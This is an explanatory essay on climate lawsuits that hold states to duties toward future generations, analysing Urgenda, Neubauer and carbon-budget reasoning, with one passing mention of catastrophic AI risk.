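# Courts enforcing state duties to future generations: climate rulings and what they imply for catastrophic AI risk

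## What climate cases about future generations ask courts to do

Climate litigation is the use of lawsuits to change how governments and companies respond to climate change. Some of these lawsuits concern what a state owes to people who will live with the consequences decades from now, including people not yet born. Since 2015, courts in several countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, have held that governments have a legal duty to limit climate change and that judges may enforce that duty.

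The lawsuits respond to a gap in time between the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. The government pays now, in public money and in higher prices that voters notice. The benefit is mostly avoided damage, much of which would have occurred after the ministers left office. The people with the most to gain are children or not yet born, so they cannot vote. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, treats climate change as a clear example of this problem, since nobody directly represents future generations when governments decide. Young people who are already alive are also at a disadvantage because the population skews older. Bookman, Doyle and colleagues point out in *Let the courts decide?* that the median German is 45, and they doubt that the young can press their concerns effectively through ordinary politics. Numbers matter less in court, where judges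 look at how badly a policy affects the claimant. The government also has to answer with documents and reasons, which it need not do when a campaigner writes to a minister.

Lawyers made this argument in court before they began winning with it. In 1989 an American lawyer, Ralph Cavanagh, told a federal court in Washington that weaker fuel-efficiency standards for cars risked irreversible climate change. Two of the three judges dismissed this as an improbable nightmare. The lawsuits that made the subject famous challenge a country's climate policy as a whole, rather than a single regulation as Cavanagh did.

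### Suing over the whole policy

In *Global trends in climate change litigation*, Setzer and Higham (2026) classify climate lawsuits by strategy and call the broadest kind of suit against a state a government framework case. These cases challenge the ambition of economy-wide climate targets and policies, or the failure to carry them out. The definition excludes suits against a single project, such as a coal mine or runway, regardless of its size.

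Seven young activists in Taiwan are suing their government, arguing, among other things, that its 2030 emissions target is too weak. Greenpeace and eight residents of the Caribbean island of Bonaire sued the Dutch state, and the Hague District Court found that the state had violated the islanders' rights. The court found that Dutch policy did not make a fair contribution to holding warming to 1.5°C, and that the state had discriminated against the islanders by failing to prepare the island adequately for future warming. The Dutch government has appealed.

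A claimant who stops one mine may see the government license another the next year. A framework ruling covers every mine, which makes it attractive to claimants but also brings judges very close to politics.

### What the claimant has to establish

Framework cases depend on positive obligations, which require a state to act to protect a right as well as to refrain from violating it. (German lawyers call the constitutional form a duty of protection.) The claimant argues that the government could have regulated those who emitted carbon dioxide and failed to, and does not have to show that the government emitted it. The duty is usually one of due diligence, which means that the state must take the measures a careful state would take but does not have to guarantee that no harm follows. Much of the dispute in a framework case is therefore about what a careful state would have done and who gets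 to decide that.

The claimant first needs standing, the legal entitlement to bring a claim in court. Rules differ, but a common version requires a direct, individual harm that the defendant caused and the court can put right. Climate change fits this badly because it harms nearly everyone. In *Carvalho*, decided in 2021, the European Court of Justice turned away families from several countries because the EU's climate policy did not affect them in a way that set them apart from the general public. Kenya's constitution, by contrast, lets any person sue to enforce the right to a clean and healthy environment without showing any loss. People who do not yet exist cannot sue anywhere, so someone alive has to bring the claim for them.

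For decades, the other great obstacle was proving causation, the link between what the defendant did and the harm. Advances in climate science have made this easier. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose conclusions governments endorse, wrote only that the evidence pointed to a discernible human influence on the climate; by 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. A government that has endorsed such a finding can hardly contest it in court. A claim can still fail if the harm is too unlikely. A Peruvian farmer sued the German energy company RWE over a swollen glacial lake above his town. According to Bookman and colleagues, the appeal court accepted in principle that one company could be liable for its share of climate damage abroad, but dismissed his case because court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 per cent.

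### Ordering the state, or reviewing its law

If a court finds a breach, it must choose a remedy, meaning what it will order or declare. Its options depend a good deal on the kind of court it is.

In a civil court, a claimant can allege that the state is breaking a legal duty, and the judge can order the state, like any other defendant, to stop or to act. In *Urgenda* in 2019, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2020. A constitutional court decides whether a statute complies with the constitution and, if it doesn't, leaves the legislature to fix the statute. Germany's did this in *Neubauer* in 2021, when it found the national climate law too vague about the years after 2030. South Korea's Constitutional Court followed in August 2024, finding no justification for a climate law without binding targets for 2031 to 2049.

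In the Dutch case, judges took the percentage from international commitments and scientific reports because no existing statute contained it. In the German and Korean cases, the courts left parliament to supply the missing numbers. A constitutional court that reviews statutes has much less to work with in a country that has never passed a climate law, although some constitutions allow people to challenge a legislature's failure to pass one.

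Courts have devised other remedies. In *Leghari* (2015), the Lahore High Court found that Pakistan's government had not carried out its own climate policy, and set up a commission of officials, scientists and civil-society representatives to make sure the government did so.

Governments often respond to such claims by invoking the separation of powers, the doctrine that the legislature, executive and judiciary have distinct functions and should keep to them. They argue that setting an emissions target is a policy decision. Whether unelected judges should have that power is a dispute as much about democracy as about law, and Belgian courts have ruled both ways in a single case. In 2021 a court of first instance held that the Belgian authorities had failed to take adequate climate measures, but that it could not itself prescribe a target. Two years later the court of appeal held that it could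 prescribe one if it left the choice of measures to politicians.

### Where the duty comes from

Claimants draw on three bodies of law, and often on several at once.

The most heavily used legal basis is the law protecting the rights of people now alive, such as the rights to life, health and family life. In the 2018 *Shrestha* case, for instance, Nepal's Supreme Court derived a duty to act on climate change from the rights to live with dignity, to food and to a clean environment. These rights can support a duty to the future because many people alive now will still be alive decades from now. A person who is 20 today will be 74 in 2080. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, an essay for an association of constitutional lawyers, distinguishes the future rights of living people from the rights of future generations. A claim about the future rights of living people involves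 an identifiable person who wants to keep enjoying constitutional rights later in life, so the court can avoid deciding whether the unborn have rights. However, the argument covers only the lifetimes of people already born, which is long enough to be useful for climate policy but would be of little use for a harm that would begin only in the next century.

Many constitutions also mention future generations explicitly. *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araujo and Koessler, 2021) reviews every national written constitution, past and present, and finds such a reference in 81 of the 196 in force at the time, or 41 per cent. The share is higher in the European Union, where JESC (2025), a Jesuit social-policy centre, counts such references in 15 of the 27 member states.

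*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes how the wording of these clauses has changed. Until 1989, future generations appeared mostly in preambles, alongside words such as liberty, justice and peace. From 1990, the wording became more concrete, referring to needs, protection and responsibility, and "environment" became one of the most common words nearby. Much of the growth in these clauses came in Africa, Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where many states were writing new constitutions after independence or the end of communism. The clauses now cover natural resources and public debt as well as the environment.

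Constitutional clauses that mention future generations can still be hard to enforce in court. Most impose a duty on the state and only some refer to rights, a difference that a commentator on Verfassungsblog (2025) says many people overlook. The holder of a right can sue on it, but there may be no one who can enforce a duty unless judges allow living people to invoke it, as the German court did with Article 20a of the Basic Law. By contrast, Norway's Supreme Court accepted in 2020 that the state's constitutional duty to safeguard a healthy environment, including for future generations, has legal content, but set a very high threshold for enforcing it. As of 2022, Araujo and Koessler reported no case in which a court had enforced an explicit right belonging to future generations. Alemanno (2024) writes in *Protecting Future People's Future* that a record number of constitutions and treaties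 mention the future, but that their promises remain unfulfilled.

Treaties are the remaining source. The 2015 Paris Agreement gives courts a temperature goal to measure national targets against, and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information and access to justice, helped the Belgian claimants establish standing. The sources overlap, because the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which the Dutch claimants relied on for the rights of living people, is also a treaty. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations contain some of the boldest international language on the subject. They declare that people not yet born have the same rights as people alive now, but no state is legally obliged to follow them.

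### How often claimants win

Setzer and Higham count more than 3,600 climate cases filed in 62 countries by the end of 2025, over three quarters of them since 2015. The United States accounts for 2,078. The count includes any proceeding in which climate science, policy or law is a material issue, even suits that try to block climate action, which made up about 12 per cent of the 2025 filings. Very few of the cases have much to do with duties to future generations.

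Since 2015, apex courts (the highest courts in their legal systems for the matter at hand) have decided 215 climate cases against governments, and more than half of the outcomes were positive for climate action. At least 49 of the 215 were framework cases, of which 18 had positive outcomes and 31 had negative ones.

The success rate in framework cases is 37 per cent. Setzer and Higham call this slightly lower than the rate for all 215 cases, which seems to understate the difference. If more than half of the 215 had positive outcomes, then at least 54 per cent of the 166 non-framework cases did, a gap of at least 17 percentage points. Apex courts have been much more willing to side with claimants over a permit or a particular decision than over a country's whole climate policy.

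A "positive" outcome is one that helped climate action, whether or not the court recognised a duty to future generations. Setzer and Higham include procedural rulings, so a decision that merely lets a case go to trial can count as positive. They also include refusals to hear a case, such as the US Supreme Court's denials of review, and a negative entry of that kind doesn't show what the judges thought of the claim. The coding is based mainly on case summaries, and Setzer and Higham acknowledge that a lost case can still move the law in the claimants' direction. With only 49 cases, reclassifying a handful would noticeably change the percentage.

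Even so, the count is useful, because a reader who knows only the famous cases will think claimants normally win. Lawyers and campaigners around the world cite *Urgenda* and *Neubauer* because the claimants won. Germany, where *Neubauer* was decided, has had many climate cases before its highest courts and a relatively low success rate. Results in North America are also poor, partly because of strict standing rules, while claimants do very well in South and Southeast Asia, where constitutions often contain environmental rights. The 49 cases are also not a random sample of the 163 or more framework cases filed between 2015 and 2025, because they are the ones that somebody had the money and patience to take to the highest courts. Many of the others are still in progress or ended in a lower court.

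A win raises two further questions. The first is whether the duty binds later governments, including one that took office promising to repeal the climate law on which the ruling depended. The second is whether the court's reasoning could extend to catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI, through misuse or loss of control, causes deaths or disruption on a national or global scale.

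## How the Dutch courts turned living people's rights into a duty to cut emissions

In November 2012 Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, asked the prime minister to commit the state to cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. The state secretary for the environment replied that she shared its concerns and that a cut of 25 to 40 per cent had always been the objective, but only as part of collective international action. Urgenda then sued the state on behalf of itself and 886 individuals.

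Urgenda won in The Hague District Court (2015), The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019). The order, which stayed the same throughout, required the state to cut annual greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The District Court based it on Dutch tort law, the law of civil wrongs, while the two higher courts based it on human rights. Leijten (2020), in *Dutch Supreme Court confirms*, calls the 2019 ruling the first final judgment anywhere to hold a state to climate goals on the basis of human rights.

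The state accepted the climate science, the aim of keeping warming below 2°C and the need for very deep cuts by 2050, but the two sides disagreed about how fast to cut emissions. Until 2011 the Netherlands had aimed for a 30 per cent cut by 2020. It then fell back on the European Union's collective target of 20 per cent. Its share of that target required cuts from 2005 levels of 21 per cent in the sectors covered by the EU's emissions trading scheme, mainly large industry and power stations, and 16 per cent elsewhere. The District Court concluded that this policy would leave Dutch emissions at most 17 per cent below the 1990 level.

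### From negligence to human rights

Under the Dutch Civil Code, anyone, including the state, commits a tort by failing to take the care they owe to others. To decide how much care the state owed, the District Court used the criteria from a 1965 judgment known as *Kelderluik* ("cellar hatch"). It considered how serious and how likely the harm was, whether the state could foresee it, and how burdensome the precautions were. The harm was grave, and the state knew about it and had not argued that cutting emissions by 25 to 40 per cent would be an undue burden. Verschuuren's *Urgenda Climate Change Judgment Survives Appeal in the Netherlands* summarises the ruling as a finding that the state was negligent because it had pursued only the targets that EU law imposed on it.

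The District Court did not let Urgenda rely directly on the ECHR, because Article 34 reserves complaints for victims of a violation and a foundation has no life or family that the state could harm. The court also thought the UN climate convention and the EU treaties were too imprecise for a private party to invoke. *The Case Between Urgenda and the State of the Netherlands* (Spijkers, 2020) explains that the court instead used these rules indirectly, to work out the minimum care the state owed and how much discretion it had.

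The state appealed on 29 grounds. Urgenda cross-appealed on one, arguing that the District Court had misread Article 34 of the ECHR, which governs who may complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, not who may sue in a Dutch court. The Court of Appeal agreed. Dutch law lets a foundation bring a claim to protect the similar interests of other people. Any resident could invoke Article 2, on the right to life, and Article 8, on private and family life, so Urgenda could invoke them on residents' behalf. The Court of Appeal could not order a cut of more than 25 per cent, because Urgenda had not contested the District Court's refusal to do so.

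The change of legal basis made the reasoning easier for courts in other countries to use, because the ECHR binds states across Europe and Dutch tort law does not. Spijkers reports that most scholars welcomed the change for that reason. It also suited Dutch constitutional law, which forbids judges to test statutes against the constitution but obliges them to apply the ECHR. But Articles 2 and 8 do not mention the environment, so the Supreme Court had to explain how they could require emissions cuts of a specific percentage.

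### The Supreme Court's argument

The Supreme Court checks whether lower courts applied the law properly but does not decide the facts again. Its official advisers, Langemeijer and Wissink (2019), recommended that it reject the state's appeal. The court rejected the appeal on 20 December 2019, and its reasoning can be set out in six steps.

1. A risk can be "real and immediate" even if the harm lies decades ahead. Strasbourg case law requires a state to act when it knows of such a risk to people's lives. The Supreme Court took "immediate" to mean that the risk directly threatens the people concerned, and not that it will materialise soon. It cited a Turkish case, *Taşkin*, in which the Strasbourg judges applied Article 8 to pollution that might appear only in 20 to 50 years. Nobody has to identify the victims in advance, since the two articles can protect the population of a whole region.
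2. Articles 2 and 8 then require suitable measures, even if it is uncertain that the danger will materialise. The state chooses the measures, and they must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it. However, a court may check whether the policy is consistent and timely, and whether the state has shown due diligence.
3. Each state answers for its own share of a common problem. The UN climate convention expects every country to act according to its responsibilities and capabilities, and international law has long held that states must not harm one another. The court also cited a UN commission's example of several states that pollute the same river, where each is responsible for its own discharge.
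4. A small share is no excuse. If it were, a country could escape its duty by pointing to its size or to its neighbours' failures. Every cut also leaves more of the carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below a stated temperature. The court concluded that no reduction is negligible.
5. International consensus can supply a minimum. Strasbourg judges interpret the ECHR in the light of "common ground" among states, and they may find it in agreements that bind nobody. If states and scientists agree clearly enough about who must do what, a Dutch court can work out the least that the Netherlands must contribute. It should do so only in clear-cut cases. The court found such agreement on a cut of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020.
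6. A state that wants to do less than the minimum has to justify it, and the Netherlands had not. The government said that it would speed up after 2020, but gave the court no account of the measures it would take or why they would be enough.

The opening steps built on existing Strasbourg case law. The Strasbourg court had already found violations after a gas explosion at a landfill site and after a mudslide, where the authorities had known of the danger but not when it would strike. The state objected that climate change, unlike a landfill, has causes and victims all over the world. The Supreme Court replied that nobody could doubt the duty if the same danger were purely Dutch, since rising seas might make part of the country uninhabitable. It held that sharing the cause with other countries reduced what the Netherlands had to do but did not remove the duty. The Strasbourg court had not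 yet ruled on climate change. The Supreme Court could have asked it for an advisory opinion, but considered the answer clear enough, and both parties wanted a ruling before the end of 2019.

The state tried to exploit a gap in the fourth step. The EU trading scheme caps total emissions from the sectors it covers and lets companies sell the allowances they do not need. If Dutch power stations burn less coal, companies elsewhere can use the spare allowances, and total emissions may not fall. The state called this the waterbed effect. The Court of Appeal answered that one cannot assume other member states will do less than the Netherlands. This doesn't quite meet the objection, which depends on what companies do with allowances under a fixed cap, not on how ambitious other governments are. But the objection applies only to the sectors the scheme covers, and the state remained free to make its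 cuts in other sectors.

The sixth step depends on how delay affects later cuts. Suppose that a country has a carbon budget equal to ten years of its current emissions. It can stay within the budget by cutting emissions to zero over 20 years, by 5 per cent of today's level each year. If it waits five years, it uses half the budget and must then reach zero in ten years, cutting by 10 per cent of today's level each year. The Supreme Court, without using numbers, likewise said that postponement makes later cuts steeper, more expensive and riskier. The state accepted this. It had also set itself a target of a 49 per cent cut by 2030, and when the Court of Appeal asked what a straight-line path to that target implied for 2020, the state gave a figure of 28 per cent.

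### The rights of people now alive

Urgenda also invoked the rights of future generations, and the state argued that Urgenda could not represent them. Neither higher court had to settle the question. The Court of Appeal found it plausible that people already living in the Netherlands, particularly the young, would face the harmful effects of climate change in their lifetimes, and the state did not dispute that Urgenda could sue for them. The Supreme Court then considered the claim on behalf of current residents. Spijkers describes Urgenda as defending future residents too, which was its aim, but the Supreme Court's reasoning did not go that far.

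The courts could base the duty on living people's rights because many current residents will still be alive when the harm occurs. The full warming effect of a tonne of greenhouse gas takes 30 to 40 years to appear, and the courts accepted that inadequate climate policy would claim hundreds of thousands of victims in Western Europe alone in the second half of the century. The judges quoted the UN climate convention's aim of protecting the climate for present and future generations to show that all states share responsibility, but they did not derive any rights for the unborn from it.

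Völkerrechtsblog's *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' Rights* (2024) treats this restraint as a strength. A court that gave rights to the unborn would have to decide which rights they hold, who speaks for them and what happens when their rights conflict with those of the living. A duty to existing people raises none of these questions, and the European Court of Human Rights also relied on the rights of living people in its 2024 *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment. People born later benefit from the cuts too, but only because the emissions that threaten them also threaten people who can already sue.

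### How a range became a floor

The figure of 25 to 40 per cent comes from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC compared scenarios that would hold greenhouse gas concentrations at about 450 parts per million, which it thought would give a better than even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. In these scenarios, developed countries' combined emissions were 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels in 2020 and 80 to 95 per cent below them in 2050. The range was wide partly because researchers had used several formulas for dividing the effort between rich and poor regions. The IPCC left out the extreme cases, in which either rich or poor regions make all the cuts. It added that the ranges did not imply political feasibility or reflect differences in cost.

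Governments then adopted the figure at successive climate conferences. The Bali conference referred to it in 2007. At Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier emissions treaty, recognised that developed countries "as a group" would need to make cuts of this size. In Durban in 2011 the wording became "at least" 25 to 40 per cent, and the conferences from 2012 to 2015 repeated it. The conferences after 2015 no longer mentioned the number.

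The state argued that the IPCC's next report, published in 2013 and 2014, had superseded it. The later report gave no figures for 2020 and described other ways of staying below 2°C. But 87 per cent of its scenarios for reaching the target assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, which no technology could do on the necessary scale. The Supreme Court thought it irresponsible to base present policy on such scenarios.

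The District Court ordered a cut of 25 per cent, the lowest figure in the range, because it had to respect the government's discretion. The Court of Appeal added that 25 per cent was not a pessimistic choice, because scientists had by then come to regard 1.5°C as a much safer limit than 2°C.

By 2018, forecasters expected emissions in 2020 to be 23 per cent below 1990 levels, with a margin of uncertainty from 19 to 27 per cent. Much of the improvement on the earlier forecast came from a new calculation method that raised the estimate for 1990, so the same emissions in 2020 counted as a larger reduction. The new forecast left the state only about two points short, but the Court of Appeal considered the danger too serious to accept a substantial chance of missing even the minimum.

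### One country's share of a group target

The argument is weakest where it turns a collective target for rich countries into a legal minimum for one of them. Two countries with equal emissions could meet a joint target of 25 per cent by cutting 10 and 40 per cent, so the joint target does not establish what either country owed.

The Supreme Court began its answer with the principle that the climate treaties make each state individually responsible. That is a weak reason to hold the Netherlands to the range of 25 to 40 per cent, because states can be individually responsible for different percentages, and the UN convention expressly provides for different responsibilities. A stronger reason is that the state had once applied the range to itself. In 2009 a Dutch minister told parliament that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent to keep the 2°C target credible, and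 the government's own target was then 30 per cent.

The court's best reason was the country's wealth. Income per head in the Netherlands was far above the average for developed countries, and its emissions per head were also very high. The EU used income per head as a starting point when it divided its target for sectors outside the trading scheme among member states, and the Netherlands received one of the highest percentages. A formula based on wealth would probably require a larger cut from the Netherlands than the group average, so 25 per cent is a cautious estimate of its share. A formula based on the cost of cutting emissions might give a lower figure, but the state did not put one forward.

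The state had a better argument. The EU as a whole was on course to cut emissions by 26 to 27 per cent by 2020, above the 25 per cent floor, and its members had agreed how to divide the work. The climate convention allows countries to meet their commitments jointly. On this argument, a country need not reach 25 per cent alone if its partners make up the difference. The Supreme Court rejected this because the state had never claimed that the EU countries had agreed to share out the 25 to 40 per cent target. They had shared out a 20 per cent target, and EU law left each of them free to go further. A government that could show an agreement to share the larger target would be in a stronger position.

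Critics can also object to the way the court used consensus. The countries that endorsed the range year after year never made it binding. The EU offered a 30 per cent cut if other developed countries made comparable efforts, and when they did not, it stayed at 20. The Supreme Court noted that governments had political reasons, including negotiating strategy, for keeping conference agreements non-binding. On this view, states agreed on what cuts were needed but deliberately did not commit to them, and the judges gave legal force to a number that the states had chosen not to make binding. The vagueness of Articles 2 and 8 makes the objection harder to dismiss. Spijkers quotes the Dutch legal scholar Janneke Gerards, who said that rights of this kind are so open that somebody has to decide what they mean today, and that the judge has this role.

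Leijten once shared these doubts. She thought it impossible to derive a precise percentage from broad individual rights, and believed the state should judge the size and timing of the cuts. The Supreme Court's judgment changed her mind, mainly because of its last step. As she reads it, the right to life obliges the state to do what is necessary, but does not itself set a 25 per cent target. Experts and governments, including the Dutch government, had said what was necessary, and the state could not explain why it had decided to do less. On this reading, the court does not have to weigh up climate policy itself, because it only asks the government for its reasons and finds that it has none.

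This is the most persuasive defence of the ruling, and the judgment largely supports it. The Supreme Court called 25 per cent an absolute minimum, but it held the state to that figure because the state had not shown that a lower one was responsible. The percentage is a default that applies when the government cannot justify a lower one, so the precedent is narrower than its fame suggests. The Netherlands had admitted the danger and dropped a stricter target without giving a scientific reason. The judges also had a specific number that governments had endorsed for years. Leijten thinks claimants elsewhere can use the *Urgenda* route only if there is similar evidence and consensus, and if the state clearly lacks a justification for departing from it. She also expects governments to learn from the case and offer better explanations, some of which may disguise inadequate policies.

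## How the German court protected future freedom against present delay

Unlike the Dutch judges, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had a climate statute to review. The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. An annex capped emissions from industry, transport, agriculture and other sectors up to that year. The Act also named greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 as a long-term goal. For the years after 2030, it did little more than instruct the government to issue an ordinance in 2025 setting annually falling emission limits. If the Bundestag, the German parliament, did not consider the ordinance within six sitting weeks, the Act counted that as consent.

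Four groups complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the country was cutting emissions too slowly. Eleven people in Germany and two environmental associations had started in 2018, before the Federal Climate Change Act existed. Ten German minors, nine people living on or near the coast, and fifteen residents of Bangladesh and Nepal brought the other three complaints. The court decided the case, *Neubauer*, unanimously on 24 March 2021 and published its order on 29 April with a press release titled *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). Most of the claims failed, and the complainants won on an argument that only one of the four groups had explicitly developed.

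### The claims that failed

The complainants relied mainly on the state's duty to protect life and health, which the Federal Constitutional Court derives from Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution. In the full order, published as *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the court accepts that this duty covers the risks of climate change, even though Germany cannot stop global warming alone. Under paragraph 152, however, the court finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions at all, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal. The duty does not specify what the government should do, and the court regards that choice as parliament's.

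The Act passed this test. It aimed at climate neutrality, so it was not manifestly unsuitable, and parliament had not simply let climate change proceed and relied on adaptation. Whether the Act fell significantly short was harder to decide. The judges noted that the 55 per cent target dated from a 2010 plan, when the government was presumably trying to stay below 2°C, whereas the Paris Agreement sets a limit of "well below" 2°C and preferably 1.5°C. But they reasoned, in paragraphs 163 to 167, that protecting the climate and protecting human health are different aims. Flood defences and cooler city layouts might keep people in Germany safe enough at 2°C, even if protecting the climate required a stricter limit. Studies also suggested that existing policies would cut emissions by only 51 or 52 per cent by 2030, but the court held that the government still had time to make up the difference.

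In *Urgenda* the Dutch Supreme Court found a breach of the right to life because the government could not justify going below a recognised minimum. The German judges asked only whether parliament had clearly exceeded its discretion, a much easier test for a state to pass.

The complainants living in Bangladesh and Nepal also lost. The court left open whether Germany owes them any duty of protection. Any such duty would differ in content from its duty to people in Germany, because Germany cannot build dykes or redesign cities abroad. The court thought Germany would have met such a duty by joining the Paris Agreement and passing laws to carry it out.

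Some summaries misstate these results. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that the Act violated the right to life and physical integrity, as well as Article 20a, the constitution's environmental clause. The court found neither violation (paragraphs 153 to 170 and 230 to 237). In *No more procrastination on climate change, says German Constitutional Court*, Schmidl writes that the judges agreed that the Act violated the fundamental rights of future generations, but paragraph 109 of the ruling states that unborn people do not hold such rights. Bodle (2021) correctly reports that the court found no breach of the duty to protect. International IDEA's error makes the precedent seem broader than it is, because anyone who believes that the court found the right to life violated will expect the ruling to apply to every government that does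 too little about a deadly risk.

### How generous emissions now become restrictions later

The winning argument was about freedom, and it begins with Article 20a of the German constitution. The article requires the state, "mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations", to protect the natural foundations of life (translation used in Albrecht 2024, *The German constitutional climate case*). The court read this as a duty to act on climate change and eventually reach climate neutrality. Individuals cannot sue on Article 20a alone, but it binds parliament, and judges may check whether parliament has complied. The court justified this constraint in paragraph 206, reasoning that elections favour the short term and future generations have no voice, so the constitution puts some limits on what a majority may decide.

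Article 20a sets no temperature limit, but parliament supplied one when it based the Act on the Paris limit. The court treated that limit as the constitutional standard, which applies until parliament openly replaces it. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, and almost none of that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere on a human timescale. A temperature limit therefore implies a finite carbon budget.

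Almost everything people do uses some of that budget, including driving, heating and, as the court mentioned, buying clothes and constructing buildings. The Basic Law protects a general freedom to act as one likes, as well as specific rights such as the choice of occupation, and at present people can exercise hardly any of these freedoms without causing emissions. If the law lets them use most of the budget by 2030, Article 20a will then weigh more and more heavily against every activity that still emits. The state will have to restrict those activities quickly, whether or not carbon-free substitutes exist, and the restrictions will be lawful because the constitution calls for them. A contributor to Verfassungsblog compares this to a driver who must stop at a certain point and will have to brake harder the longer they keep up their present speed.

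The Federal Constitutional Court concluded that the emission amounts for the years up to 2030 already affected freedom after 2030. It called this an "advance interference-like effect" (*eingriffsähnliche Vorwirkung*), which matters legally because the state must justify any interference with a freedom and show that the burden is proportionate. That test is much stricter than the one for a duty of protection. The complainants had accused parliament of doing too little. By treating generous emission amounts as the first stage of a later interference, the court could apply the strict test to what looked like an omission. The same reasoning answered the objection that nobody had yet lost any freedom. Emissions are practically irreversible, and a complaint in 2031 might come too late to help, so the court allowed people to complain while parliament can still change course (paragraph 130).

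Proportionality usually means weighing a burden against the purpose it serves. The court also applied it to how burdens are divided between generations. Under paragraph 192, one generation may not consume large parts of the carbon budget while making a fairly small share of the effort, if those who follow would then face drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. The court describes fundamental rights in this role as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom". On its account, a slow climate policy protects people's freedom to drive, build and travel for a few years and then takes more of it away, though politicians often defend such a policy as respect for that freedom. For example, a ban on fuel that emits carbon dioxide restricts people's freedom far less if a carbon-free transport system is already running.

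The argument assumes that later governments will obey Article 20a. A parliament that ignored it in 2035 and let emissions continue would not stop anyone from driving. The court replies that the effect on freedom is legal as well as factual, since the constitution does not permit unlimited warming. That is reasonable, because a constitutional court can hardly assume that the constitution will be ignored. But Article 20a does not have absolute priority, and paragraph 198 would allow the state to exceed the temperature limit under strict conditions, for example to protect fundamental rights. Harsh restrictions after 2030 were therefore a serious risk, not a certainty. The reasoning also requires a binding duty to stop emitting at some point. Without one, high emissions today would still endanger people's safety later, but a court would struggle to show that they committed the state to restricting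 anyone's freedom.

### Working through the carbon budget

The IPCC estimated that from 2018 onwards the world could emit 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide and still have a 67 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. For 2°C, the figure was 1,170 gigatonnes. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a body of experts, chose a limit of 1.75°C. It gave Germany 1.1 per cent of the global budget, matching its share of the world's population, which came to 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020.

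The court compared this budget with the emissions allowed by the annex to the Act, which it estimated at about 7 gigatonnes of all greenhouse gases from 2020 to 2030. Carbon dioxide makes up about 88 per cent of German emissions, so slightly more than 6 gigatonnes would count against the budget, leaving less than 1 gigatonne for all the years after 2030. Taking 88 per cent of 7 gigatonnes gives 6.2, which leaves 0.5. At the rate the annex allowed for 2030, about 0.48 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the remainder would last about one more year.

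If anything, the court's estimate favoured the government. The annex gives energy figures for only three years. If the gaps are filled with straight lines, all sectors together come to about 7.4 gigatonnes. Of that, 88 per cent is about 6.6 gigatonnes, which leaves almost nothing. The annex also omits emissions from land use and Germany's share of international flights and shipping.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the budget. The table below compares the Advisory Council's figure with a smaller one that some of the complainants put forward and a larger one for a 2°C limit. Half the gap between the IPCC's two budgets is 375 gigatonnes, and giving Germany 1.1 per cent of that adds about 4.1 gigatonnes to the Council's figure to reach the larger one. The last column assumes that emissions fall in a straight line from their 2030 level of 0.48 gigatonnes a year to zero over *T* years,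 for a total of 0.24*T* gigatonnes.

| German budget from 2020 | Basis | Left after 2030 | Time to reach zero after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 gigatonnes | Complainants' figure, by population | Nothing: the budget runs out in 2025 | None |
| 6.7 gigatonnes | Advisory Council, 1.75°C | 0.5 gigatonnes | About 2 years |
| 10.8 gigatonnes | Same method, 2°C | 4.6 gigatonnes | About 19 years |

On the largest budget, Germany could take until about 2050 to reach zero, which was the Act's target year. The Act's numbers therefore fit together reasonably well if the aim is 2°C. This is consistent with the court's suspicion, in paragraph 242, that the 55 per cent target was never designed for the stricter Paris limit. With a budget for a temperature limit only a quarter of a degree lower, Germany would have to stop almost all carbon dioxide emissions within about two years.

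Scientific uncertainty is large enough to move Germany from one row to another. The IPCC thought its global budgets could be wrong by 400 gigatonnes in either direction from uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions alone. Germany's share of that error is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two thirds of its budget. Uncertainty about how much warming has already occurred could add or remove another 250 gigatonnes worldwide.

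Science also cannot settle how to divide the global budget. Germany produces almost 2 per cent of current annual emissions, so a division by current emissions would give it nearly double its share by population. It is also responsible for 4.6 per cent of historical emissions, so a formula that counted past emissions against countries would give it much less than its share by population. The court acknowledged that Article 20a does not prescribe a formula, but added that Germany may not pick whatever share it likes. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* argues that the judges could not overcome this uncertainty about what distribution is fair. The criticism is correct, but it weakens the decision less than it might seem to, because the court did not rely on the figure of 6.7 gigatonnes being right.

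The uncertainty in the budget estimate helped the government on Article 20a but counted against it on freedom. Under Article 20a, the judges would not use such an uncertain estimate as an exact benchmark, and in any case the Act nearly exhausted the budget without exceeding it. When the court turned to freedom, it reasoned that the real budget could as easily be smaller than larger (paragraph 228). Parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm, even before the science is settled, so it had to prepare for the possibility that very steep cuts would be necessary after 2030.

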